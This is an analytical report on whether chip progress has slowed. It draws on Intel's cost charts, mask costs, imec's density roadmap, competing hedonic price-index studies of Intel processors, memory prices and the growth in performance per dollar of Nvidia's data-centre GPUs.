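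Wafers got more expensive to process at each node, but manufacturers sometimes offset this by moving to larger ones. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one but costs less than 2.25 times as much to process. Intel switched to 300-millimetre wafers around 2002. In 2005 it expected to move to 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre node, but neither Intel nor any other manufacturer did. Without larger wafers, the cost per square millimetre has kept rising.

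Intel showed the result to its investors in 2015. Flamm read these values off the chart, with the 130-nanometre node set to 1:

| Node | First product | Wafer cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
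| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Processing a square millimetre of silicon cost two and a half times as much in 2014 as in 2002, but each transistor took up so much less area that its cost still fell about ninefold.

### Intel's two versions of its own history

Three years earlier, Intel had shown investors a different chart of the same costs. The table gives the annual fall in cost per transistor that Flamm calculated from each chart, dating each node by the quarter when Intel launched its first processor at that node.

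| Move to | Launch | Intel's 2012 chart | Intel's 2015 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 31.5% | 12.0% |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 30.1% | 15.6% |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 27.9% | 18.1% |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 17.9% | 14.2% |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| 14 nm | 2014 | not shown | 19.2% |

On the 2012 chart, the cost of a transistor fell quickly until 2007 and then much more slowly. On the 2015 chart, it never fell quickly, and the largest drop came at the latest step. Between the 90-nanometre and 22-nanometre nodes, the cost fell about ninefold on the 2012 chart and less than fourfold on the 2015 chart.

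Flamm suspects that Intel changed its definition of transistor density. It used to divide the number of transistors on a real processor by the processor's area. It seems to have switched to the theoretical area a transistor needs under the rules of the node, which leaves out the extra room that wiring takes in real designs. Intel's later formula is a weighted average of the densities of two standard circuits, with 60 percent of the weight on a simple logic gate and 40 percent on a circuit that stores one bit.

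This explanation is incomplete, because leaving out a growing amount of wasted space should make costs appear to fall faster, but they fall more slowly on the 2015 chart at every node that both charts cover. Cache may explain part of the difference. Intel added a lot of it to its processors in the 2000s, and memory packs transistors more tightly than logic does, so the old method would have counted the added cache as progress in manufacturing. The 2012 chart also includes the move to larger wafers in its first step, while the 2015 chart seems to use 300-millimetre wafers throughout. The change in wafer size could explain much of the difference at 90 nanometres, but not at the later nodes.

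The 2015 chart also included a forecast that a transistor at 10 nanometres would cost 41 percent less than one at 14. Flamm calculated that this meant a fall of 21 percent a year on Intel's planned schedule, and that the delay until late 2019 reduced it to 9.7 percent. The 9.7 percent is correct, but the 21 percent is too high because it assumes a gap of two and a quarter years between the nodes, which was the gap between 22 and 14 nanometres. On the dates Flamm lists, the planned gap was three and a quarter years, so the forecast comes to about 15 percent a year. The delay still cut the annual decline by more than a third, even if Intel fully met its cost target.

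### Contract customers and the price of masks

Companies that design chips but have no factories, however, reported that their costs per transistor were falling more slowly or not at all. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which pay contract manufacturers called foundries to make their chips, all said so publicly around 2012. The slowdown began after the 28-nanometre node. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre node, and their graphics chips stayed at 28 nanometres from 2011 to 2016. Some foundries agreed that costs were a problem. Samsung's head of foundry marketing said in 2015 that transistors had become more expensive at the 14-nanometre node and that their cost would keep rising.

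The costs reported for Intel and for its competitors could both be accurate, because they include different things. Intel's figures cover wafer processing. The customers' charts probably also cover what they spend before the first wafer, mainly on design and masks. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and the lithography machine projects light through it or off it. Each design needs its own set, which in the past had 10 to 30 masks.

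At the 130-nanometre node in 2001, a set of photomasks cost $450,000 to $700,000. At 14 nanometres, estimates range from $10 million to $18 million, more than 20 times as much. Over the same period, the cost of processing a wafer rose about 2.5-fold, from $2,500–4,000 to roughly $6,200–10,000, if Intel's 2015 chart is a fair guide. Designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nanometres in 2004 and $270 million at 16/14 nanometres in 2014, according to an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Flamm cites.

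The mask cost per wafer depends on how many wafers a company orders. A $10–18 million mask set adds $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer in an order of 5,000, but $100 to $180 in an order of 100,000. Intel, which sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, could treat masks as a minor cost, while a firm with a low-volume product could find that moving to a new node made its transistors more expensive. Flamm thinks these economies of scale are the most plausible reason why Intel's costs kept falling when others' did not, though he does not rule out that Intel had better technology.

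TSMC's newest node, the 2-nanometre N2, raises density by 15 percent on a mixed chip, so its transistors are more expensive if a wafer costs over 15 percent more than a 3-nanometre one. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, and estimates in the trade press differ widely. Early ones put a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000, compared with $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, while later ones put the increase at only 10 to 20 percent. An increase of 50 percent would make each transistor 30 percent more expensive, and an increase of 10 percent would make it 4 percent cheaper. Even a 4 percent fall is far smaller than the 20 to 30 percent a year that the industry once took for granted.

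### What the chipmakers say

In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead just after launching an expensive new line of graphics cards. A few days later Pat Gelsinger, who then ran Intel, said the opposite. According to Digital Trends, TSMC reportedly charged Nvidia more for the new chips than Samsung had charged for the previous ones, but the top model, the RTX 4090, has more than twice as many transistors as the RTX 3090 on nearly the same area. The RTX 4090 therefore supports Gelsinger's view if the law is about density and Huang's if it is about cost. Comparing the two cards overstates manufacturing progress, however, because Nvidia had changed suppliers and moved to a much better node in one step.

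Both men had a commercial interest in what they said. Nvidia buys its wafers and had to explain its prices to customers who expected each generation to be better value. Intel makes its own chips, was starting to make them for other companies, and needed people to believe that its next nodes would arrive on time. AMD, which also buys its wafers, agreed with Nvidia about cost. Chris Hall of AMD told Digital Trends that the company knew how to build chips with twice the transistors but that "we can't afford to keep doubling".

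In a talk at MIT in late 2023, Gelsinger conceded that the doubling now took closer to three years. That admission probably deserves more weight than either slogan, since it went against Intel's interest. In a 2021 chapter, Flamm wrote that he knew of no claim by Intel since September 2017 that its cost per transistor was still falling faster than in the past. Huang has since said that Nvidia's AI systems improve much faster than Moore's law, but that claim is about performance, not the cost of a transistor.

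### The roadmap to 2041

The research centre imec, which develops manufacturing methods with most of the large chipmakers, updated its forecast in May 2026. It expects new nodes every two to three years until 2041. How much each node increases density depends on the size of the standard cell, the small block of transistors from which designers build logic. A cell's width depends on the spacing between gates, and its height depends on how closely its rows of transistors and wires can be packed. The table combines figures from Always Be Curious and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The last column gives the product of the two lengths relative to N2.

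| Node | Year | Gate spacing | Cell height | Cells per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1× |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2× |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2× |

A 3.2-fold increase in density over twelve years is one doubling about every seven years, whereas doubling every two years would give a 64-fold increase. Nearly all of the gain comes from making cells shorter rather than from reducing gate spacing, which TrendForce reports stays at 42 nanometres from the A10 node, around 2030, through A5.

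For the first few nodes, designers can increase density by removing wires from each cell and moving the power supply to the back of the chip, which frees room on the front. After that they will have to stack transistors. The two opposite kinds of transistor in a CMOS gate have always sat side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, places one on top of the other. Always Be Curious cites Intel experiments in which stacking shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent. Mujtaba, in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, gives imec's estimate of a 1.6- to 1.8-fold gain in density.

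imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* places the first stacked transistors at the A7 node. How soon that will be is uncertain. Always Be Curious expects A7 in the early 2030s, while the version of the roadmap that Mujtaba describes gives 2034 and has A3 arriving in 2040, and its dates mark the end of development, not the start of production. TrendForce reports doubts about whether manufacturers will adopt stacking at A7 at all, since the gate spacing there is the same as at A10. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes another option for that node, which is to split a chip into layers, make each with the technology that suits it, and join them. The largest CFET circuit that TrendForce mentions is a TSMC test circuit of about 1,000 transistors.

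Stacking can raise density without making transistors cheaper. A second layer of transistors adds steps to the processing of every wafer, and if those steps raise the wafer's cost by more than 60 to 80 percent, each transistor costs more than before. Flash memory, used for storage, is an encouraging precedent. Micron stopped shrinking its flash cells at 16 nanometres and began stacking them because building upwards with existing equipment was cheaper than moving to another node. But flash makers can form many identical layers of cells together, while a CFET stacks two different transistors, each with its own connections.

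Imec's roadmap eventually replaces the silicon channel with sheets of other materials only a few atoms thick. Researchers have built three microprocessors from such materials so far. According to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), these chips have about as many transistors as Intel's 4004 of 1971, though the most advanced handles 32 bits at a time, compared with the 4004's four.

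## Have quality-adjusted chip prices stopped falling quickly?

Chipmakers mostly keep their costs secret, but outsiders can see list prices and test chip speed. Economists therefore often judge technical progress in chips by how quickly prices fall after adjusting for quality improvements. By this measure, desktop processors became about 50 percent cheaper each year in the late 1990s. For roughly 2009 to 2014, estimates of the annual fall range from about 3 percent to 42 percent, even though most start from the same Intel price lists. The evidence points to a fall of roughly 10 to 20 percent a year in that period, much slower than before but faster than in the official statistics.

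### How a price index handles a better chip

Suppose chip A costs $200 and scores 100 on a speed test. A year later its maker launches chip B, which also costs $200 and scores 125. Buyers now get 25 percent more speed for their money, so each unit of speed costs 20 percent less.

A matched-model index compares only the prices of products on sale in both periods. Suppose a maker sells chip A for $200, then launches chip B, which offers 25 percent more speed per dollar. B has no earlier price, so in its launch year the index depends entirely on A. If the maker cuts A to $160, which makes the two chips equally good value, the index correctly falls by 20 percent. If the maker leaves A at $200 and withdraws it a year later, the index never moves, because from then on it compares B only with itself. The maker could do this every year for a decade and the index would show no change, while speed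 per dollar rose more than ninefold.

A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price varies with quality, and then measures how much prices changed for chips of equal quality. A simple version looks like this:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × later

- a is a constant.
- b is the premium for better chips. If b is 1, a chip that is 1 percent faster costs about 1 percent more. If b is 2, it costs about 2 percent more.
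- "later" is 1 for prices from the later period and 0 for prices from the earlier one.
- d is the change in the logarithm of price at equal performance. A d of −0.22, for example, means a fall of 20 percent.

If b is 1, a chip as fast as B would have cost $250 when A came out, so B's price of $200 is 20 percent lower. If b is 2, such a chip would have cost $313, and the fall is 36 percent. The measured fall in price between the same two chips therefore depends heavily on how steeply prices rise with speed within a single price list.

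*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of two Intel processors. Intel introduced the i5-6400 at $182 in 2015 and its replacement, the i5-7400, at the same price in early 2017. Both had four cores, the same amount of cache and the same power rating, but the new chip ran at 3.0 gigahertz instead of 2.7. Adjusted for clock speed alone, the price fell about 7 percent a year. A strict matched-model index would record no fall.

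### The official index goes flat

The US Producer Price Index (PPI) tracks the prices that American producers charge. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles it, used a matched-model index for processors. Flamm gives these average rates:

| Period | Annual change in the PPI for processors |
|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | −50% |
| 1999–2004 | −49% |
| 2005–2007 | −38% |
| 2007–2011 | −11% |
| 2011–early 2015 | −3% |

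In the year to January 2015 the index fell by only about 1 percent. The bureau stopped publishing it that spring, apparently because of confidentiality concerns.

Byrne and colleagues considered this a puzzle, because Intel's desktop chips were still getting much faster every year. Higher manufacturing costs could have cancelled out these gains only if new chips had become more expensive at launch, but the average launch price of the chips they studied fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013.

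Intel had, however, changed how it set its list prices, which it publishes for trays of 1,000 chips. Within four quarters of launch, it cut the price of every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about 60 percent of those introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. Adams and Sawyer followed the lists to 2019, by which time most quarters passed with no change to any existing chip's price. Between the end of 2016 and the start of 2017, for example, Intel changed none of the prices of the 125 desktop chips that stayed on its list. Because existing chips now usually kept the same list price, the official index was bound to flatten whether or not progress had slowed.

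Nobody outside Intel knows why its list prices became rigid. Intel may have kept its older chips at full price to make more money from them, or it may have gone on cutting prices through private discounts that the lists do not show. It had given large discounts before. Byrne and colleagues cite a report that its rebates to Dell came to $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007, and the European Commission's antitrust case over its discounting ended in a decision against the company in 2009. "We don't see what the transaction prices really are, and neither does BLS," Stephen Oliner, one of the three economists behind the study, said in Bloomberg View's *Breaking Moore's Law?* (2015).

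### The case that prices kept falling fast

Byrne and colleagues argued that a hedonic index could solve the problem if it measured quality by the performance a chip gives its user. They took Intel's quarterly list prices for desktop chips introduced from 2000 to 2013 and found SPEC benchmark scores for 177 models, about half of them. For each pair of consecutive years they ran the regression above, measuring performance as the average of a chip's integer and floating-point speed scores, and then linked the yearly changes into an index.

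The regression used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip. If Intel gave bigger private discounts as a chip aged, the list prices of old chips were higher than what buyers paid. If it did not, old chips were poor value and few people bought them, but the regression would count them as heavily as bestsellers because Intel does not publish sales by model. Using early prices reduces the error in both cases, even if Intel also discounted new chips, provided those discounts did not change systematically over time or between models.

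The table gives their average annual price changes. The characteristics regressions replace the SPEC score with seven technical features, including clock speed, number of cores and cache size.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score, first four quarters | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Characteristics, first four quarters | −41% | −18% | −14% |
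| Characteristics, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |
| Official PPI | −48% | −26% | −6% |

All five indexes fell at similar rates from 2000 to 2004, when Intel was still cutting the prices of old chips. After that, only the indexes built on SPEC scores kept falling at the old rate, and of those, only the one limited to early prices did so until 2013.

The team's main defence of SPEC scores is that clock speed stopped being a good guide to performance after 2004, when it stalled while Intel improved its chips in other ways. Until then, a regression on technical features could rely on it. The team calculated the change in chip quality using each kind of regression. With SPEC scores, quality rose every year. With technical features, it rose slowly from 2004 to 2010 and not at all from 2010 to 2013, much like clock speed. The team argued that anyone who trusts the second result has to believe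 either that chips barely improved or that buyers barely cared about the improvement.

Evidence from laptop chips gives some support to a middle position. Few laptop chips had SPEC scores, so Sophie Sun used other benchmarks in a student thesis that the team cites. She found that prices fell by 20 to 30 percent a year over about a decade. The decline slowed after 2010, but less than the decline in the PPI did.

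### Why the estimate is so high

An annual fall of 42 percent seems too large for the improvement in chips. Performance on the SPEC speed tests grew about 21 percent a year in this period, averaging Flamm's figures for integer and floating-point programs. Launch prices fell 11 percent a year. If b were 1, these two trends would lower the price of performance by about 26 percent a year.

The regressions for 2009 to 2013 give values of b between 2.6 and 2.9. At 2.6, a chip that is 21 percent faster counts as 64 percent more valuable, and the quality-adjusted price falls about 46 percent, close to the published figure. Much of the estimate therefore depends on whether buyers who paid so much extra for faster chips were paying for speed.

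The prices of three Intel chips suggest that buyers were often paying for something other than speed. The i3-6100, i7-4790K and i7-5960X have almost identical SPEC speed scores (73, 71 and 72), but they have two, four and eight cores, and Intel listed them at $117, $339 and $999. The speed test runs one program at a time, so extra cores barely affect the score, but buyers pay for them. Chips with more cores and cache also often have somewhat higher speed scores, so a regression that includes only the speed score attributes the value of those features to speed, which pushes b up.

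Launch prices may also appear to have fallen so much because computer makers began running SPEC tests on more of the cheaper models. Among chips with SPEC scores, the average launch price dropped from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while among chips without scores it only fell from $198 to $170. Byrne and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by computing a matched-model index for each group, and the two indexes followed similar paths. But a matched-model index follows each chip separately, so it cannot detect a change in the mix of chips. A hedonic index can correct for such a change only if the score reflects why the cheaper chips are cheap.

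### The case that prices nearly stopped falling

Flamm started from the same Intel lists but kept every desktop chip and every price. For each of 162 pairs of consecutive price lists from 1996 to 2014, he regressed price on many features, including design family, ordinary and maximum clock speed, memory bandwidth, cores, cache, built-in graphics and power rating. From 2000 onwards, these regressions explained 91 to 99 percent of the variation in list prices, compared with an average of about 45 percent for regressions on SPEC scores alone. He also built indexes running to late 2010 from internet retailers' advertised prices.

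| Period | List prices, hedonic | List prices, matched-model | Retail prices, hedonic | Official PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2001–Apr 2004 | −50% | −49% | −40% | −47% |
| Apr 2004–Jan 2006 | −10% | −11% | −5% | −25% |
| Jan 2006–Jan 2009 | −35% | −32% | −20% | −29% |
| Jan 2009–Nov 2010 | −13% | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| Nov 2010–Jul 2014 | −3.5% | −2.3% | – | −4.2% |

The pause from 2004 to 2006 coincides with the period when Intel's Pentium 4 design had run into its heat limit. The faster fall afterwards coincides with the arrival of the Core 2 Duo chips, Intel's response to strong competition from AMD. The widely quoted 3.5 percent covers only the last period. From mid-2009 to mid-2013, roughly the years for which the other team found 42 percent, Flamm's index fell by about 7 percent a year.

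He gave three reasons for not relying on a benchmark score alone.

SPEC scores add little information beyond a chip's design family and a handful of other features, which explain about 99 percent of the variation in scores between models. But the importance of these features varies a great deal with the test. Flamm estimates that doubling the number of cores raises the integer speed score by about 3 percent and the integer rate score, which measures performance when many programs run at once, by about 77 percent. The value an economist assigns to an extra core therefore depends on which score they use.

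**Features affect cost as well as speed.** Chips from the same wafer differ slightly, so Intel tests them, sells the fastest as expensive models, and disables faulty sections of others to sell them as cheaper ones. Two chips with the same SPEC score can cost different amounts to make, and their prices reflect that. Buyers also value low power use and built-in graphics, which do not raise the score.

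**People change what they use computers for.** A fixed average of test programs assumes that they do not.

### The simulation

Flamm used invented chips to show how leaving out features can distort the result. His chips differ in three ways. Some run at a higher clock speed than others, half have a newer design, and half have a "turbo" feature. Speed is the clock rate plus 500 for the newer design and plus 200 for turbo. In the first period half the chips run at a clock rate of 1,000 and half at 1,500, and in the second period every chip runs 500 faster. The price depends partly on speed and partly on manufacturing cost:

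price = 650 + 4 × clock rate + 1,500 × newer design + 2,400 × turbo − 10 × later

Flamm simulated 10 million chips, setting the true fall in price for an unchanged chip at $10. He then added random noise to the prices and ran several regressions. Those that included enough of the chips' features estimated a fall of about $10, while the one that used speed alone estimated a fall of $75.

The error arises because the price of speed depends on its source. An extra unit of speed costs $4 if it comes from the clock, $3 from the newer design and $12 from turbo. Within a single period, chips differ in speed for all three reasons, and the regression estimates an average price of $4.13 per unit. The later chips gained 500 units entirely through the clock. The regression predicts that they will cost $2,065 more, but they cost only $1,990 more, and it treats the $75 difference as a fall in price.

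The mistaken estimate is 7.5 times too large, but both falls are small relative to the chips' average price of about $7,600 in the first period. The true fall is about 0.1 percent of that price, and the mistaken one is about 1 percent. The simulation proves that a regression with only a performance score can be wrong, but not that this kind of error could turn a fall of 7 percent into one of 42 percent. The error could also go the other way. If the later chips had gained speed through the expensive turbo feature, the regression would have undervalued the improvement.

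### Were there hidden discounts?

Flamm also tested the suspicion that Intel had started to discount its older chips privately. An early draft by the other team had suggested that this change came after 2006. Flamm reasoned that some of the discounts should have reached shops, because large computer makers resell spare chips to distributors and retailers. From around 2006, a chip's retail price should therefore have started to fall further below its list price as the chip aged.

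He compared monthly retail and list prices for 163 Intel desktop chips from 2000 to 2010. At a given list price, the retail price fell about 0.6 percent for each month of a chip's age, a rate that was statistically the same before and after 2006. Retail prices had become stickier along with list prices.

The test is informative mainly about small buyers. Only about 20 percent of Intel's processors went to small computer makers and retailers as boxed products, and Byrne and colleagues replied that Intel could have charged these buyers the list price while giving big customers private discounts. The retail data also stop in 2010, just before list prices almost stopped changing. Flamm acknowledges that Intel's pricing may have changed again in 2010 or 2011, after the antitrust cases, but he could not test this.

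He also objected to using only early prices. Intel's economic expert told the European Commission that a new processor sells in low volumes for its first three to five quarters. An index limited to the first four quarters therefore gives most weight to chips that are not yet selling in large numbers.

### Sawyer and So's replication

Two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Sawyer and So, re-ran the SPEC regression for 2009 to 2013 on their own copy of Intel's public data, still using only early prices. They found that prices fell 45 percent a year, close to the original estimate of 42 percent, and then changed the measures of quality.

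| Measures of quality in the regression | Annual fall in price, 2009–2013 | Share of price variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC speed score | 45% | 65% |
| SPEC rate score | 30% | 84% |
| Both scores and seven features | 9% | 96% |

Switching from the speed score to the rate score, which does reward extra cores, removed a third of the fall in prices. Byrne and colleagues, however, had reported that the two scores gave very similar results. Sawyer and So also ran regressions with all 512 possible combinations of the nine measures. Prices fell by an average of 14 percent a year across these regressions, and fell fastest in the one with only the speed score. Flamm points out that the use of early prices therefore cannot explain why the two camps disagree, since Sawyer and So used them throughout.

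The replication shows that the 42 percent estimate is fragile, but it is weaker evidence for any particular lower figure. A regression that explains nearly all the price differences between chips on one list can still give a wrong estimate of how prices changed from one list to the next. In the fullest version, the speed score has a negative estimated effect on price, which would mean that buyers paid less for faster chips. This happens because the nine measures overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects cleanly.

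### How chip features can hide a fall in price

Regressions with many features are also biased once list prices stop changing. Flamm's include a separate term for each design family, which captures any price difference specific to that family. When Intel launches a new family, its chips appear only on the later of the two price lists being compared. The regression can't separate unusually good value in the new family from a general fall in prices, so the family's term includes the whole difference. In the next comparison, the family is on both lists at unchanged prices, so the improvement never enters the index.

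This did not matter much when Intel cut the prices of old chips to match new ones, because the index reflected the improvement through those cuts. Intel made few such cuts after 2010, which is probably one reason why Flamm's hedonic and matched-model indexes fell by almost the same small amounts from 2010 to 2014.

Adams and Sawyer give an example from late 2017, when a regression on chip features showed prices falling by about 2 percent in one quarter. When they added separate terms for chips that had just entered the market and chips that were about to leave it, the estimated price change for all other chips became exactly zero, because Intel had not changed any of those prices. The 12 new chips were 27 percent cheaper than their features predicted. The whole decline came from new products, and a regression that gives new products their own term leaves that decline out of the index unless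 someone adds it back.

Of the two main studies, the one based on speed scores probably overstates the fall in prices, because it attributes the value of other features to speed. The one based on features probably understates it, because it misses much of the gain from new designs.

A check that needs no regression gives a rate between those estimates. Adams and Sawyer averaged the scores of Intel's desktop chips on PassMark, a commercial benchmark that rewards extra cores. Chips listed at $200 to $299 averaged 3,484 in early 2009 and 11,221 at the end of 2019, and chips at $300 to $399 improved by almost the same proportion. Performance at a roughly constant price therefore grew about 11 or 12 percent a year, so the price of a given level of performance fell about 10 percent a year. The averages count every listed chip equally, regardless of sales. They also cover the late 2010s, when processors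 improved more slowly, so quality-adjusted prices probably fell somewhat faster from 2009 to 2013. The two indexes that Sawyer and So preferred, which ran from 2009 to 2017, both fell by about 11 percent a year.

### What the official index does now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics accepted that its old method had stopped working. Its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) announced a hedonic model for desktop processors, starting with the data for January 2018. Every quarter, the bureau tests different combinations of features, always including the PassMark score, and keeps the one that best predicts the prices of chips left out of the calculation. It later built a similar model for server processors, using SPEC scores.

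The first desktop estimate was a rise of 0.7 percent, and the server model's, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics data, was no change. But the desktop model used only 81 observations and its estimate had a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true change in that quarter could easily have been a fall of several percent.

Adams and Sawyer tested how much such small samples matter. They created large artificial populations of chips that resembled Intel's, calculated each index on the whole population, and recalculated it on many small samples. The bureau's simple model came closer to the full-population results than more elaborate hedonic models did, because its estimates varied less. But it was still often far off. For late 2017, its typical error was about 1.1 percentage points, while the fall being measured was about 1.7 percent. In the simulation based on 2014 data, an index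 that assumed no price change was more accurate than any of the hedonic indexes against three of the four benchmarks.

In the four quarters they studied, they measured price falls of 3.9 percent in late 2012, 1.1 percent in 2014, 1.6 percent in 2015 and 1.7 percent in 2017. A full year at those rates would lower prices by 4 to 15 percent. Actual annual falls were probably smaller, since they chose quarters in which Intel launched and withdrew many chips. They also warn that different formulas give different answers and that there is no special reason to treat any one of them as the true rate.

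### Prices can stall when technology does not

Even a perfect price index would measure what Intel charged, which depends only partly on technology. When several firms compete hard, lower costs soon lead to lower prices, but a dominant firm can keep more of the savings. According to Intel's 2015 chart, its cost per transistor fell by 13 to 19 percent a year between 2010 and 2014. If that is right and Flamm's index is even roughly right, Intel passed on only part of its savings. AMD was a much weaker rival by then, which gave Intel the opportunity to keep the rest, and Flamm notes that Intel made a determined effort to raise its profit margins from about 2010.

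This makes processor prices weaker evidence for either side. A slow fall does not prove that manufacturing had stopped improving, and a 10 percent fall in the price of performance might have been larger in a more competitive market.

### Memory chips and contract manufacturing

Memory prices avoid some of these problems. A memory chip's quality depends mostly on how many bits it stores, and many brokers trade the chips on a world market, so posted prices stay close to what buyers pay. The table shows average annual price changes for DRAM, the computer's main memory, and for flash memory. Flamm took the figures up to 1999 from a matched-model index of world DRAM prices and the later ones from the Bank of Korea's export price indexes.

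| Period | DRAM | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | −46% | – |
| 1980–1985 | −43% | – |
| 1985–1990 | −25% | – |
| 1990–1995 | −17% | – |
| 1995–1999 | −46% | – |
| 1999–2005 | −29% | −31% (from 2001) |
| 2005–2011 | −38% | −27% |
| 2011–2016 | +2% | −13% |

DRAM prices did not fall between the end of 2011 and the end of 2016, and flash prices fell at about half their earlier rate. Disagreements over benchmarks cannot account for this. But five years is a short time in this market. DRAM prices also fell slowly from 1985 to 1995, when a series of trade disputes affected prices worldwide, and then fell by 46 percent a year. By 2011 three companies made 80 to 90 percent of the world's DRAM, which may also have kept prices up. The strongest sign of a technical cause is that the memory makers cited one. Micron repeatedly told investors that growth in DRAM was slowing because of "scaling limits",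 the industry's term for shrinking that is no longer economical.

The slowdown was milder in contract manufacturing. The economists David Byrne, Kovak and Michaels built a quality-adjusted index of what foundries charge for finished wafers. According to Flamm, it fell by 16 percent in 2005, by 11 to 12 percent in each of the next three years, and by 8 to 9 percent in both 2009 and 2010. The index ends too early to test the complaints that Nvidia and other foundry customers made around 2012. Estimates of TSMC's latest wafer prices conflict, so they do not settle whether transistors are still getting cheaper for these customers.

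## Have AI chips restored the old pace?

By the early 2010s the quality-adjusted price of desktop processors was falling by only 10 to 20 percent a year. AI chips have improved much faster. The peak speed of Nvidia's best data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) has grown almost as quickly as Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. Performance per dollar has grown by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year, well above the recent rate for desktop chips but below the 1990s rate. Some of that growth came from changes that designers can make only once.

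### Why matrix arithmetic suits many slow units

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, is built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights and adds up the results. For a whole layer, this means multiplying two tables of numbers, called matrices. To get one entry of the answer, a chip multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, pair by pair, and adds the products. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, the answer has about 16.8 million entries, and no entry depends on any other.

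Almost all of this work can therefore run in parallel, so Amdahl's law hardly limits it. GPU designers can use the extra transistors of each new node to add multipliers without raising the clock speed. Most data-centre GPUs run at 1 to 2 gigahertz, a third or less of the top speed of a fast desktop processor. The slower clock allows a lower supply voltage, which cuts the energy used each time a transistor switches. Nvidia's H100 does about a quadrillion (a million billion) 16-bit operations per second. At just under 2 gigahertz, that is more than 250,000 multiplications, each with an addition, per clock cycle.

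Matrix arithmetic also needs few instructions per calculation. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2023), reports that an ordinary processor that reorders its instructions uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to handle each one, while a 16-bit addition itself takes 0.032 picojoules. In a matrix multiplication the order of work is known in advance, so one instruction can start dozens of calculations.

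The end of Dennard scaling also affects GPUs. Because voltage is nearly fixed, adding multipliers increases a chip's power use. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the power rating of Nvidia's top data-centre GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

### How fast are AI chips improving?

Whether AI chips have restored the old pace depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. Computers usually store numbers with fractions in 64, 32 or 16 bits (FP64, FP32 and FP16), and more bits give more precision. Scientific simulations often need FP64, while neural networks work well with FP16 or lower precision.

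Del Sozzo and colleagues gathered the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs and fitted an exponential trend to each measure. They used peak performance, the most operations per second the hardware can do under ideal conditions.

| Measure, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| FP16 performance per chip | 62% |
| FP32 performance per chip | 51% |
| FP64 performance per chip | 20–40% |
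| Memory bandwidth | 23% |
| Launch price | 15% |
| FP16 performance per dollar | 41% |
| FP32 performance per dollar | 31% |

If they keep only the fastest GPU of each year, FP16 performance grows by 69 percent a year, which they describe as only a little below the growth of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. The per-dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation. General prices rose by about 2.5 percent a year over the period, so the 41 percent growth would be about 44 percent in constant dollars.

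Scientists who need FP64 have done much worse. The lower figure in the table is for GPUs with few FP64 units, and even Nvidia's top chips have lost FP64 performance since the H100 of 2022. By 2025 AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at FP64.

Launch prices also don't reflect which chips people buy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated performance per dollar for the 24 AI chips for which it has both sales and price data, weighting each chip by the money spent on it. It found that performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year in constant dollars from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI measured performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in the format. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both,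 so switching to shorter numbers does not normally count as progress.

The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 49 percent figure depends on where the period begins and ends, because three years cover little more than one move to a new chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year. The fitted line is steeper because average performance per dollar dipped in 2023, when the expensive H100 took over most spending.

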